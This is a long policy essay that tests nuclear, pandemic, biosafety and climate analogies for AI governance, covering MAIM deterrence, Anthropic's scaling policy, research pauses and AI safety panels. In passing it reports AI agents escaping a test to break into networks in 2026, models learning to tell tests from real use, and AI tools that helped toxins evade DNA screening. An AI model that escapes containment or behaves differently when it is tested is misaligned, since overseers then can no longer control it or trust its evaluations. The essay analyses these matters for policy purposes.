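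Military documents use the language of a race without mentioning the Manhattan Project. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, found the phrase "AI arms race" in the defence secretary's strategy of January 2026, in a sentence about making software components easy to replace. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the strategy treats moving too slowly as now riskier than moving imperfectly, but the budget did not reflect this. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and did not explain what powers the force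 would have.

The United States has no Manhattan Project for AI, despite much talk of one. The original worked because the physicists knew what they were trying to make and only a government would pay for it. Nobody can specify superintelligence the way Los Alamos could specify a critical mass, and private investors are already paying for AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the analogy "breaks down rather quickly" for such reasons, though he sees a use for the institutions the project left behind, which became the Energy Department and its laboratories.

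The Manhattan Project can also be invoked to argue for safety research rather than a race. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a crash programme on how to control AI. It also traces the idea of an international atomic agency to a 1946 report that grew out of the Manhattan Project. That is true, but the report came after the bomb, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who wants the agency before the weapon.

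### Who has a finger on the button?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She names three parts of the comparison that analysts have neglected: who has the authority to act, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme would use up both.

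Gibbons thinks the comparison is helpful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can decide almost alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, although that harm would come later, through people who misuse it. Some nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first, and polls find most Americans uneasy with the present rule.

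Aschenbrenner used the same image for the opposite purpose, writing that "random CEOs" should not have the nuclear button. He wanted the government to have it instead, which in the United States means a president who needs nobody's consent to use it. Gibbons's argument gives reason to doubt that this would be much safer.

Requiring a second signature, an idea borrowed from nuclear policy, may suit AI releases better than missile launches. The usual defence of letting one person order a launch is that enemy warheads could land within half an hour, which leaves no time to consult anyone. Releasing an AI model involves no such deadline. The closest equivalent is the fear that a competitor will release first, so talk of a race creates the urgency that an actual attack would create in the nuclear case. But a second signature on releases would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's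 agents, because those agents escaped from a test inside the company.

The bomb comparison is weakest on safety. An essay by the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Bombs do have accidents, as in 1961, when a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and a single low-voltage switch kept one of its hydrogen bombs from going off. Engineers could address that danger with better switches because a bomb doesn't try to get around its safeguards.

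This difference undercuts the idea of winning an AI race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage only if it outpaced every rival system. That probably means letting AI improve itself, so fast that there is almost no time to develop reliable control. In 1945, by contrast, the United States could be sure it controlled the bomb it had built.

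### Threatening one another's data centres

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, also reject a Manhattan Project for AI, drawing on nuclear strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that a state with the only superintelligence could overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore spy on the project, then corrupt its training data or bribe its staff, then hack its cooling systems or power stations, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. If every government expects this response, none has much reason to start such a project.

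The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They use the bomb comparison to argue against racing, though their plan also has the United States compete hard in AI chips and in military AI short of superintelligence.

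Nuclear tests are hard to hide, which helped deterrence between nuclear powers. Days after the first Soviet test in 1949, American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then, according to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials refused to believe the evidence. A superintelligence would leave no such trace in the air, and governments may not agree that one exists until some time after it does. DeepSeek's cheap, capable models surprised Washington in 2025 even though the company published them. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that spies will provide the evidence instead, since AI companies employ thousands of people, use ordinary office software and need enormous buildings. Their argument is persuasive about detecting a project, but less so about judging how close it is to succeeding.

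AI improves by degrees, so it is also hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the dangerous point at AI that does AI research with no human involvement, since progress might then accelerate out of control. That is a sensible place for a line, but companies approach it gradually. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) notes that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. Even at that stage, people could argue for years about whether anyone had crossed the line.

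Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), concludes from this that speeding up could make the world more stable. She thinks most of the danger lies in the long ambiguous period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that haste is already making developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also assumes that the ambiguity ends when AGI arrives, but the Modern War Institute expects recognition of AGI to be slow, which would prolong the ambiguity.

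The third support for nuclear deterrence was survivable forces, such as missile submarines, which guaranteed that an attacked country could hit back. MAIM needs the opposite, because its threat works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI projects to remain vulnerable. They argue that burying a giant data centre would take several times as long as building one above ground, and would leave its power stations and chip factories exposed. But destroying a data centre does not destroy the model if the owner has copied the weights elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how to train another.

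The hardest problem with MAIM is that a government has to attack first. Under mutual assured destruction, it needs to act only after it has been attacked, but under MAIM it has to attack based on intelligence about something that has not happened yet. In 1963 and 1964 American officials seriously considered a strike on China's nuclear programme. Moscow showed no interest in helping, President Johnson's advisers decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States did not strike even when China had no nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb Chinese data centres now is hard to believe.

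*Superintelligence Strategy*'s best reply is that bombing is probably unnecessary, because quiet sabotage would do. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but it only delayed Iran. Sabotage quiet enough to pass for a software bug also fails to deter, because the victim doesn't learn that another attempt would be sabotaged too. To reduce the risk of escalation, the paper recommends that governments agree on which projects are unacceptable, place large data centres far from cities, and use AI inspectors that reveal only whether someone is breaking the rules. With these measures, MAIM looks much more like a treaty and needs the same verification technology.

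### Gaps that were not there

In early 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, warned that people were calling DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder (2026) compare the two episodes in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* to ask how real the present race is. The comparison is useful because historians know what happened after Sputnik.

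When the Soviet Union launched a satellite in 1957, it showed that it could also launch a warhead. Late that year, American intelligence judged that it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which would get the new American missiles, gave higher estimates than the other services. Khrushchev added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. In 1961 it had dozens of launchers ready for intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had four.

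America went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country had built more than it needed because it could not be sure what Moscow would do. The Soviet Union, humiliated over Cuba in 1962 and badly outnumbered, spent the rest of the decade catching up in a race that America's mistaken fears had helped to start.

The Manhattan Project, like the missile gap, involved overestimating a rival. Refugee physicists feared a German bomb, and that fear drove the work. But Germany had given up on a crash programme in 1942, and Allied investigators found good evidence of this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because the German threat had gone.

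*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who say a slower America would let China win are misreading Beijing's capabilities. The comparison is partly right, because China has so small a share of the world's AI computing power that it would struggle to race far ahead during an American pause. But the best Chinese models are real and only months behind, whereas the Soviet missiles hardly existed. The source of the numbers is a better parallel. Singh complains that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them, much as the Air Force profited from its missile estimates. This is true of unreleased models, but outsiders test the released ones all the time.

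### Would they race anyway?

The missile gap shows that a false belief can feed an arms race. It is weaker evidence about the effect of language, because Kennedy's government knew by 1961 that the belief was false and kept building missiles. The Air Force wanted them, and so did the congressmen whose districts made them.

Comparing AI to the atomic bomb can encourage a race or discourage one, depending on whether the listener thinks of monopoly or of mutual destruction. Suppose a government expects to gain G, relative to racing, if both sides slow down, and to lose L if it slows down alone. If p is the chance that its rival also slows down, slowing down is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, or when p > L/(G + L). When G and L are equal, p must exceed 50%. If the government believes, as Trump said before the Washington summit, that "whoever wins AI, wins", L may be much larger. If L is nine times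 G, the government must be more than 90% sure that its rival will slow down, and governments are unlikely to be that sure. But the bomb also brings to mind a disaster that both sides would share. If fear of that disaster makes G nine times larger too, the threshold returns to 50%.

It is hard to establish whether the comparison has pushed anyone to race, because there are other reasons to do so. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the threat to Google's search business was enough for its managers to declare a "code red". Companies whose lead over free models lasts a few months have to keep improving their own models regardless of the comparison. Armies would also want AI even if nobody compared it to the bomb.

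Still, profit doesn't easily explain some decisions. In May 2015, before there was a chatbot market to win, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming, that it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first, and that they might start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company they founded that year. Altman reasoned like the physicists who, in 1939, feared the atomic bomb and therefore wanted to have it before Hitler did. The comparison may only have named a plan he already liked, but fear of a rival was plainly part of that plan.

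Washington's first sweeping controls on chip exports to China also came before the boom, in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them partly to a national commission on AI chaired by Schmidt and to a small circle of officials and researchers, some of whom had worked for the commission. ChatGPT came out a month later, so a commercial race in chatbots can't have caused the controls. Military rivalry between the two governments was already considerable by then and could have caused them.

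The most direct evidence concerns regulation rather than the speed of development. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order under which AI companies would voluntarily submit new models for federal review. He postponed it, explaining that the United States was leading China and that nothing should get in the way. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recounts the episode and adds that Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Opposition from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly played a part. An industry-funded political committee that argues regulation would give China "global AI superiority" had also raised more than $125 million in a year. The race may have been Trump's reason or only his excuse, but the argument worked, and opponents of regulation keep using it.

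Race talk probably does more to make AI companies harder to slow down than to speed them up, since competition already drives them about as fast as their money and chips allow. An article in Lawfare points out that a race is a poor image for AI development, because there is no finish line short of conquering the competitor, and because the leader's discoveries leak, so moving faster can speed up its rivals too. Manhattan Project comparisons hide the lack of a finish line because that project did have one, the first atomic bomb test in New Mexico in July 1945.

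Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries that such comparisons are comforting. People who cite the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it and that the West won the Cold War, so the comparison implies a happy ending. This can make a race that nearly ended in disaster in 1962 look as if it was safe to run.

### Guardrails, in theory

Ferguson draws the opposite lesson from the same years and wants a new détente built on AI arms control. He describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and thinks that calming the superpower race would ease the pressure on the companies.

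The superpowers have taken one step of this kind, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later the congressional commission published its call for a Manhattan Project. The Arms Control Association describes a growing international consensus on human control over nuclear use, but without agreed definitions or a way to hold anyone to account.

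Talks on AI itself started late. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the leaders paid little attention to the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). By Xi's return visit in September, journalists were comparing the moment to the Cuban Missile Crisis, though Siobhan Kennedy reported in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that nobody expected a truce. No truce came, but Axios reported that the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

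The channel most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and it meets the test for a borrowed remedy better than most. The hotline worked because each side might mistake an accident for an attack and would need to learn the truth quickly. It required no inspections, and neither side gave up any weapons. If anything, AI increases governments' need for such a channel. After the break-ins of 2026, a Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its network would have good reason to ask whether a person had sent it.

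The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without naming any, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America could not find that agreement in any written statement from the talks.

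It is unclear how much the bomb comparison contributed, since worry about AI agents, a trade truce that both leaders wanted to protect, and public opinion could each explain a dialogue. Trump had told Reuters earlier that month that guardrails were acceptable as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition allows a hotline, which would not reduce either country's lead, but probably rules out a limit on training.

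## What can AI safety learn from pandemics and laboratory biosafety?

A virus threatens the United States and China alike, which makes the pandemic an attractive comparison for people who want worldwide rules on AI. But advocates often conflate pandemics with laboratory biosafety. A pandemic spreads through the whole world, and the usual remedies are stockpiles, early warning and emergency powers. In a biological laboratory, people handle dangerous organisms on purpose, and the safeguards are sealed rooms, graded precautions and occasionally a decision not to run an experiment. An AI model that criminals have already downloaded is more like an outbreak, and one that a company is still training is more like a laboratory culture.

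### A virus has no investors

The most useful lesson of pandemics is the need to act early. When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, infections doubled roughly every three days, so a week's delay multiplied them about fivefold. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, almost half the total. Governments had to act while the numbers still looked small, and campaigners say the same is true of AI.

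AI and epidemics grow for different reasons, though. An epidemic grows because each infected person infects others, and any measure that brings the average below one new infection per case makes it shrink. AI improves largely because companies spend more on it. If they spent less, it would improve more slowly, but existing models would not get weaker. The comparison would fit better if AI took over AI research and each advance sped up the next. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legal speed limits to prevent this.

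Lockdowns gained time for vaccines, which arrived within a year because researchers already had a good idea of how to make them. Slowing AI down would instead gain time for research on controlling it, and nobody knows how long that will take.

Preparedness carries over better. Masks, ventilation and spare hospital beds help against almost any respiratory disease, including new ones. Similarly, software with fewer flaws is harder to break into, whether for a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

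Disease surveillance carries over in part. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the life of each type of AI incident into six phases, as epidemiologists do with infections, and matches measures to the phases, from early-warning monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits. An incident type can also slip back from controlled to uncontrolled if a safeguard stops working, much as a disease can when a drug fails. But health officials hear about outbreaks from doctors, who have little reason to hide a case of measles. An AI company is often the first to know about its own incident and has the most to lose by reporting it. (Governments have hidden outbreaks for similar reasons, as China did with SARS in 2003.)

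The larger difference is in financial incentives. Airlines and restaurants lost a great deal of money because of measures against Covid-19, and some fought those measures, but none wanted more infections. Those who build, fund and use AI mostly want more of it. During lockdowns people gave up other things to get rid of the virus, whereas limits on AI would mean giving up some of the AI itself. AI is therefore hardly a shared enemy, and even the virus united governments less than one might have hoped. In 2020 they outbid one another for masks, and in 2021 rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine supply.

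### Waiting for a small disaster

Some campaigners hope that AI will have its own warning event, as nuclear weapons did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Preparing for a warning shot* explains why. Pauses and compulsory oversight look politically impossible now because governments are bad at regulating dangers they have not seen. After an incident, advocates would only be asking governments to respond to a failure that had already happened. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports that many researchers expect costly rules to need such an event, because the benefits of prevention are spread over everybody while the costs fall on a few.

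Covid-19 is a severe test of this hope because it was much worse than a warning, causing between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), a MIRI researcher treats the aftermath as a practice run for AI. Since early 2021, the researcher had been urging people to seek a ban on gain-of-function research, which in this debate means making pathogens more dangerous or contagious in order to study them. Governments had not stopped this research by October 2022, although only a handful of publicly funded scientists wanted to do it and it had hardly any money behind it. The researcher argued that if governments could not stop it after a pandemic, they would not stop AI, which has enormous sums behind it.

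Governments did spend more than three years negotiating a Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, but it cannot take effect without an annex on sharing pathogens. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that negotiators have failed to agree on one since July 2025.

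The annex is meant to settle a trade in which countries that find a dangerous pathogen quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. African governments want the samples and data to stay with countries or regions, and they want manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before gaining access. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that the September 2026 talks ended without consensus, with delegates still working on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". In November, member states recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be more than seven years after the outbreak began, which is longer than the four years since ChatGPT's release.

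Poorer countries have some bargaining power in these talks because vaccine makers need their pathogen samples. Few countries have anything that AI developers need as badly, so it is hard to see what most could trade for a say in an AI treaty.

The United States reversed some of its pandemic preparation. The White House office that Congress created for pandemic preparedness had almost no staff by the middle of 2025. That August the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had arrived first against Covid-19. The country left the WHO in January 2026.

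Part of the reason was a backlash against public-health authority. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that limited officials' powers in an epidemic. People remembered closed schools and lost businesses, and nobody could point to the particular people the closures had saved. A rule that prevented an AI disaster would have the same problem, because people would notice its burdens but never see the disaster it prevented.

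Yet smaller outbreaks have sometimes changed policy quite effectively. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003, and two years later governments agreed on new International Health Regulations, which require them to report outbreaks that may cross borders. After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law to allow emergency approval of new tests. It approved its first Covid-19 test in early February 2020, less than a month after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. These were narrow changes, agencies already existed to carry them out, and no industry lost a product. Many people want AI, though, and a commenter on the MIRI researcher's post recalled a finding by the philosopher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them.

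*Warning shots* replies that Covid-19 is the wrong precedent. It argues that politicians could mostly delay acting on other disasters because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas advanced AI would threaten the powerful too. It adds that governments grasped the importance of the atomic bomb before anyone had detonated one. But this reasoning applies only to politicians who already believe AI is dangerous, and the warning event was supposed to convince them of that.

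The kind of disaster matters as well. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions an incident would have to meet to serve as a warning, including that it comes early enough, shocks people, and makes them hostile to further AI development. People would also have to blame AI for it. A pandemic that somebody made with AI's help would shock people, but they might not blame AI. Scientists still have not settled where Covid-19 came from, and an engineered virus might carry no sign that its maker had used a chatbot. Doctors would also be using AI to fight the pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that companies might respond by asking to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defence.

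The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 met the condition on blame, though they did little damage. Since then the United States and China have set up their channel for incidents, and according to Amodei, a White House accord has advocated steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. The break-ins may not have caused either measure. Both measures imposed little burden, and neither required anyone to stop building anything.

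### Four kinds of laboratory

The laboratory comparison has had more practical effect, because Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on biosafety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Biosafety levels come from a manual that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building design.

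| Level | Biological laboratory | Anthropic's AI equivalent in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill; an open bench and hand-washing | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program; no special measures |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella; restricted access, and cabinets for work that may create a spray | Early signs of dangerous abilities; training to refuse harmful requests, filters, and security against opportunistic thieves |
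| 3 | Germs that can kill when someone inhales them, such as tuberculosis; inward airflow and two sets of self-closing doors | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited extent; security against non-state thieves, and expert attempts to misuse the model before release |
| 4 | Often fatal germs with no proven treatment, such as Marburg virus; air-supplied suits in an isolated zone | Anthropic planned to define this before it trained a level 3 model |

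Anthropic copied the principle that precautions should rise with the danger, with each level adding to the one below. It also distinguished the risks of possessing a model, which might escape or be stolen, from the risks of letting people use it. The levels worked as conditional promises. If tests showed that a model had level 3 abilities, Anthropic had to have the level 3 protections in place or else pause training or delay the release.

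The hard part was finding out which level a model needed. A microbiologist who orders tuberculosis bacteria knows in advance what they can do, but an AI developer has to test a new model to discover its abilities. Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might develop a dangerous power. The company also acknowledged that its higher levels would cover systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens.

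Laboratories and AI companies also have different motives to be careful. When a laboratory is careless with Marburg virus, the first person to fall ill is likely to work there, whereas a careless AI company may harm people who have no connection to it. A laboratory that skipped suits and airlocks would gain little over its competitors and could lose its funding, but an AI company that skips precautions may release its model months earlier.

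### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* repeatedly, and the document includes a log of the early changes. From October 2024, the policy's levels no longer described models, only sets of safeguards. This brought them closer to biosafety levels, which describe laboratories rather than germs. Anthropic also replaced detailed lists of controls with the results that the controls should achieve. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define each level before reaching the one below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups.

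Two months later, Anthropic put the level 3 safeguards into effect for the first time, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Separate AI models now check what users ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because the policy pushed it to build better filters at a reasonable cost.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It then rewrote the policy completely, separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it does not. The company also publishes nonbinding goals, and reports on its models' risks every three to six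 months. It uses the old safety levels only as labels for the safeguards it already has.

Anthropic explained that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the highest standards alone. A RAND report had called the top level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

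A smaller change shows the commercial pressure better. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' dangerous models. Its 2026 policy allows this type of argument, that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk others already pose, but the board and the company's oversight trust must approve any decision that depends on it. A biosafety officer would not accept another laboratory's unsafe handling of Marburg virus as a reason to relax containment.

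GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also implies that the borrowed remedy did not hold once it became burdensome. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, so the weakness is unlikely to be Anthropic's alone.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. In the terms of the 2023 policy, holding back a release reduces the risk from users but not the risk of theft or escape, since the models still exist.

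### Scientists who stopped

Biologists have twice paused dangerous research, as many AI campaigners want AI developers to do. In the early 1970s they learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this might create a microbe that spread cancer. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that scientists then called for a voluntary worldwide halt to the riskiest experiments. Everybody in universities and industry observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions. Researchers would match their precautions to the estimated risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

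In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Its examples of earlier pauses included human cloning and gain-of-function research. None of the leading AI companies paused.

The Asilomar halt worked in a small field that depended on public money. Genentech, the first big company to sell products of the new technique, was not founded until 1976. Paul Berg, who helped to organise the meeting, wrote in Nature in 2008 that publicly funded scientists need to agree on rules early, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field. By that standard, AI researchers missed their chance some years ago. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, which means far fewer people would have to agree. Competition law might be an obstacle, since regulators are generally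 suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back a product.

Even among biologists, agreement has weakened. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, although Chinese regulations prohibited the work and other researchers had known about it. He went to prison for three years. When leading scientists called for a global moratorium, equally prominent scientists opposed it. Vermeer thinks the technical risks are easier to agree on than the ethics, which is discouraging for AI, where people disagree about both.

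The US government imposed the second pause. In 2011 two teams had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax, flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially covered about 20 existing projects, and the NIH later let about half of them continue. Funding resumed in December 2017 with an extra review, which covered only a handful of projects in the following years.

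The Biden administration had written a broader review policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and suspended it at home until officials had written stricter rules. They had 120 days and missed the deadline. So the MIRI researcher's example looks less hopeless than it did in 2022. But the restriction took five years, and it came from an administration that was withdrawing from the WHO and believed Covid-19 had leaked from a Chinese laboratory. The order owed more to distrust of health officials than to any plan to prevent pandemics.

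Both American measures withheld government funding. The government pays for most of this research, so it can stop much of it this way without a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI get their money from customers and investors, so a funding pause doesn't transfer to frontier AI. A government that wanted the same result would need legislation, and would have to defend it against the companies.

### Containing a product

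A laboratory can keep its viruses sealed in because its job is to produce knowledge, which can be shared without releasing them. AI companies earn most of their money by letting outsiders use the model. They compromise by keeping the weights inside and selling only the answers. This is real containment, but it leaks because competitors can train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its commitment to guard level 2 models against distillation.

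Theft is also harder to notice and to undo. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, and every copy works as well as the original. Germs multiply too, and laboratories have lost control of them. SARS infected researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic had ended, and the Beijing leak spread to other people and killed one of them. Health officials could trace and isolate the patients' contacts, but nobody can trace copies of a file that way.

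Vermeer draws a similar lesson from encryption software, whose export the United States long restricted. The restrictions probably slowed its spread, but the determined users who most worried the government got it anyway.

Insiders are a threat at both biological laboratories and AI companies. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an Army laboratory, and the government tightened its vetting of people who handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its level 3 security must withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model than to steal one. This reasoning is plausible for the danger Anthropic had in mind at that level.

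An open-weight model can only be contained before release. The developer could do this as biologists do with weakened bacteria, by removing the dangerous ability from the model itself, so that it does not matter who gets a copy. Some researchers try this by leaving texts on dangerous biology out of the training data. That may work for narrow knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus, but it is much less promising for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

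### When the danger is biological

The comparison between AI and pathogens becomes literal if a model helps someone make a pathogen. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge it can run, so the company can no longer argue confidently that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, because knowing the theory is different from growing a virus. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely.

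Ordinary biosecurity applies directly to AI-assisted bioweapons, without an analogy. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA, and suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. This check works whichever AI model the customer consulted, including an open-weight one with no safeguards, because somebody still has to make the physical weapon.

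AI can weaken the screening of DNA orders. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in Science in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team worked with DNA suppliers on an upgrade that caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. American law at the time did not require suppliers to screen their orders.

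## Is climate diplomacy a good model for AI?

DNA suppliers can screen orders because biologists broadly agree on which sequences are dangerous. AI experts have no comparable agreement. Governments that want one have copied the arrangements for climate change, under which a standing panel of scientists reports what is known and governments meet every year to decide what to do. AI now has its own versions of the panel and the meetings.

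### The panels and the summits

The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The scientists who work on its reports review existing research rather than doing new research for it, and they publish an assessment every six or seven years. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept it. This makes the process slow and the text cautious, but governments can't easily disown the summary afterwards.

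The closest AI counterpart to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first AI summit and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The team published two short updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. In the second edition, the experts reported that several companies had added safeguards after tests could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. They also found that models had got better at telling a test from real use. Like the IPCC, the experts recommend no policies. But governments do not approve their text, which makes it quicker to write and easier to ignore, and the United States did not back the second edition.

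The UN has since created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly voted for it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is meant to write one summary report a year, the first for a UN dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026.

The AI summits have produced declarations and one set of promises from companies. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the only one with "safety" in its name. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks like Anthropic's, which is probably the summits' most concrete result so far. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. More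 than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it was mostly about voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI.

Climate conferences are meetings of the parties to a treaty, the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change. The treaty has a secretariat and requires its members to report their emissions, so unresolved issues return every year even if the host would rather drop them. The AI summits have no treaty, so each host can change the agenda.

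### What the climate panel had to work with

The IPCC could summarise the evidence because there was a lot of it, mostly in the same units. The chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, when the air held about 315 parts per million. It now holds more than 425. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice extend the record back 800,000 years, and anyone with the right instrument can repeat the modern measurements.

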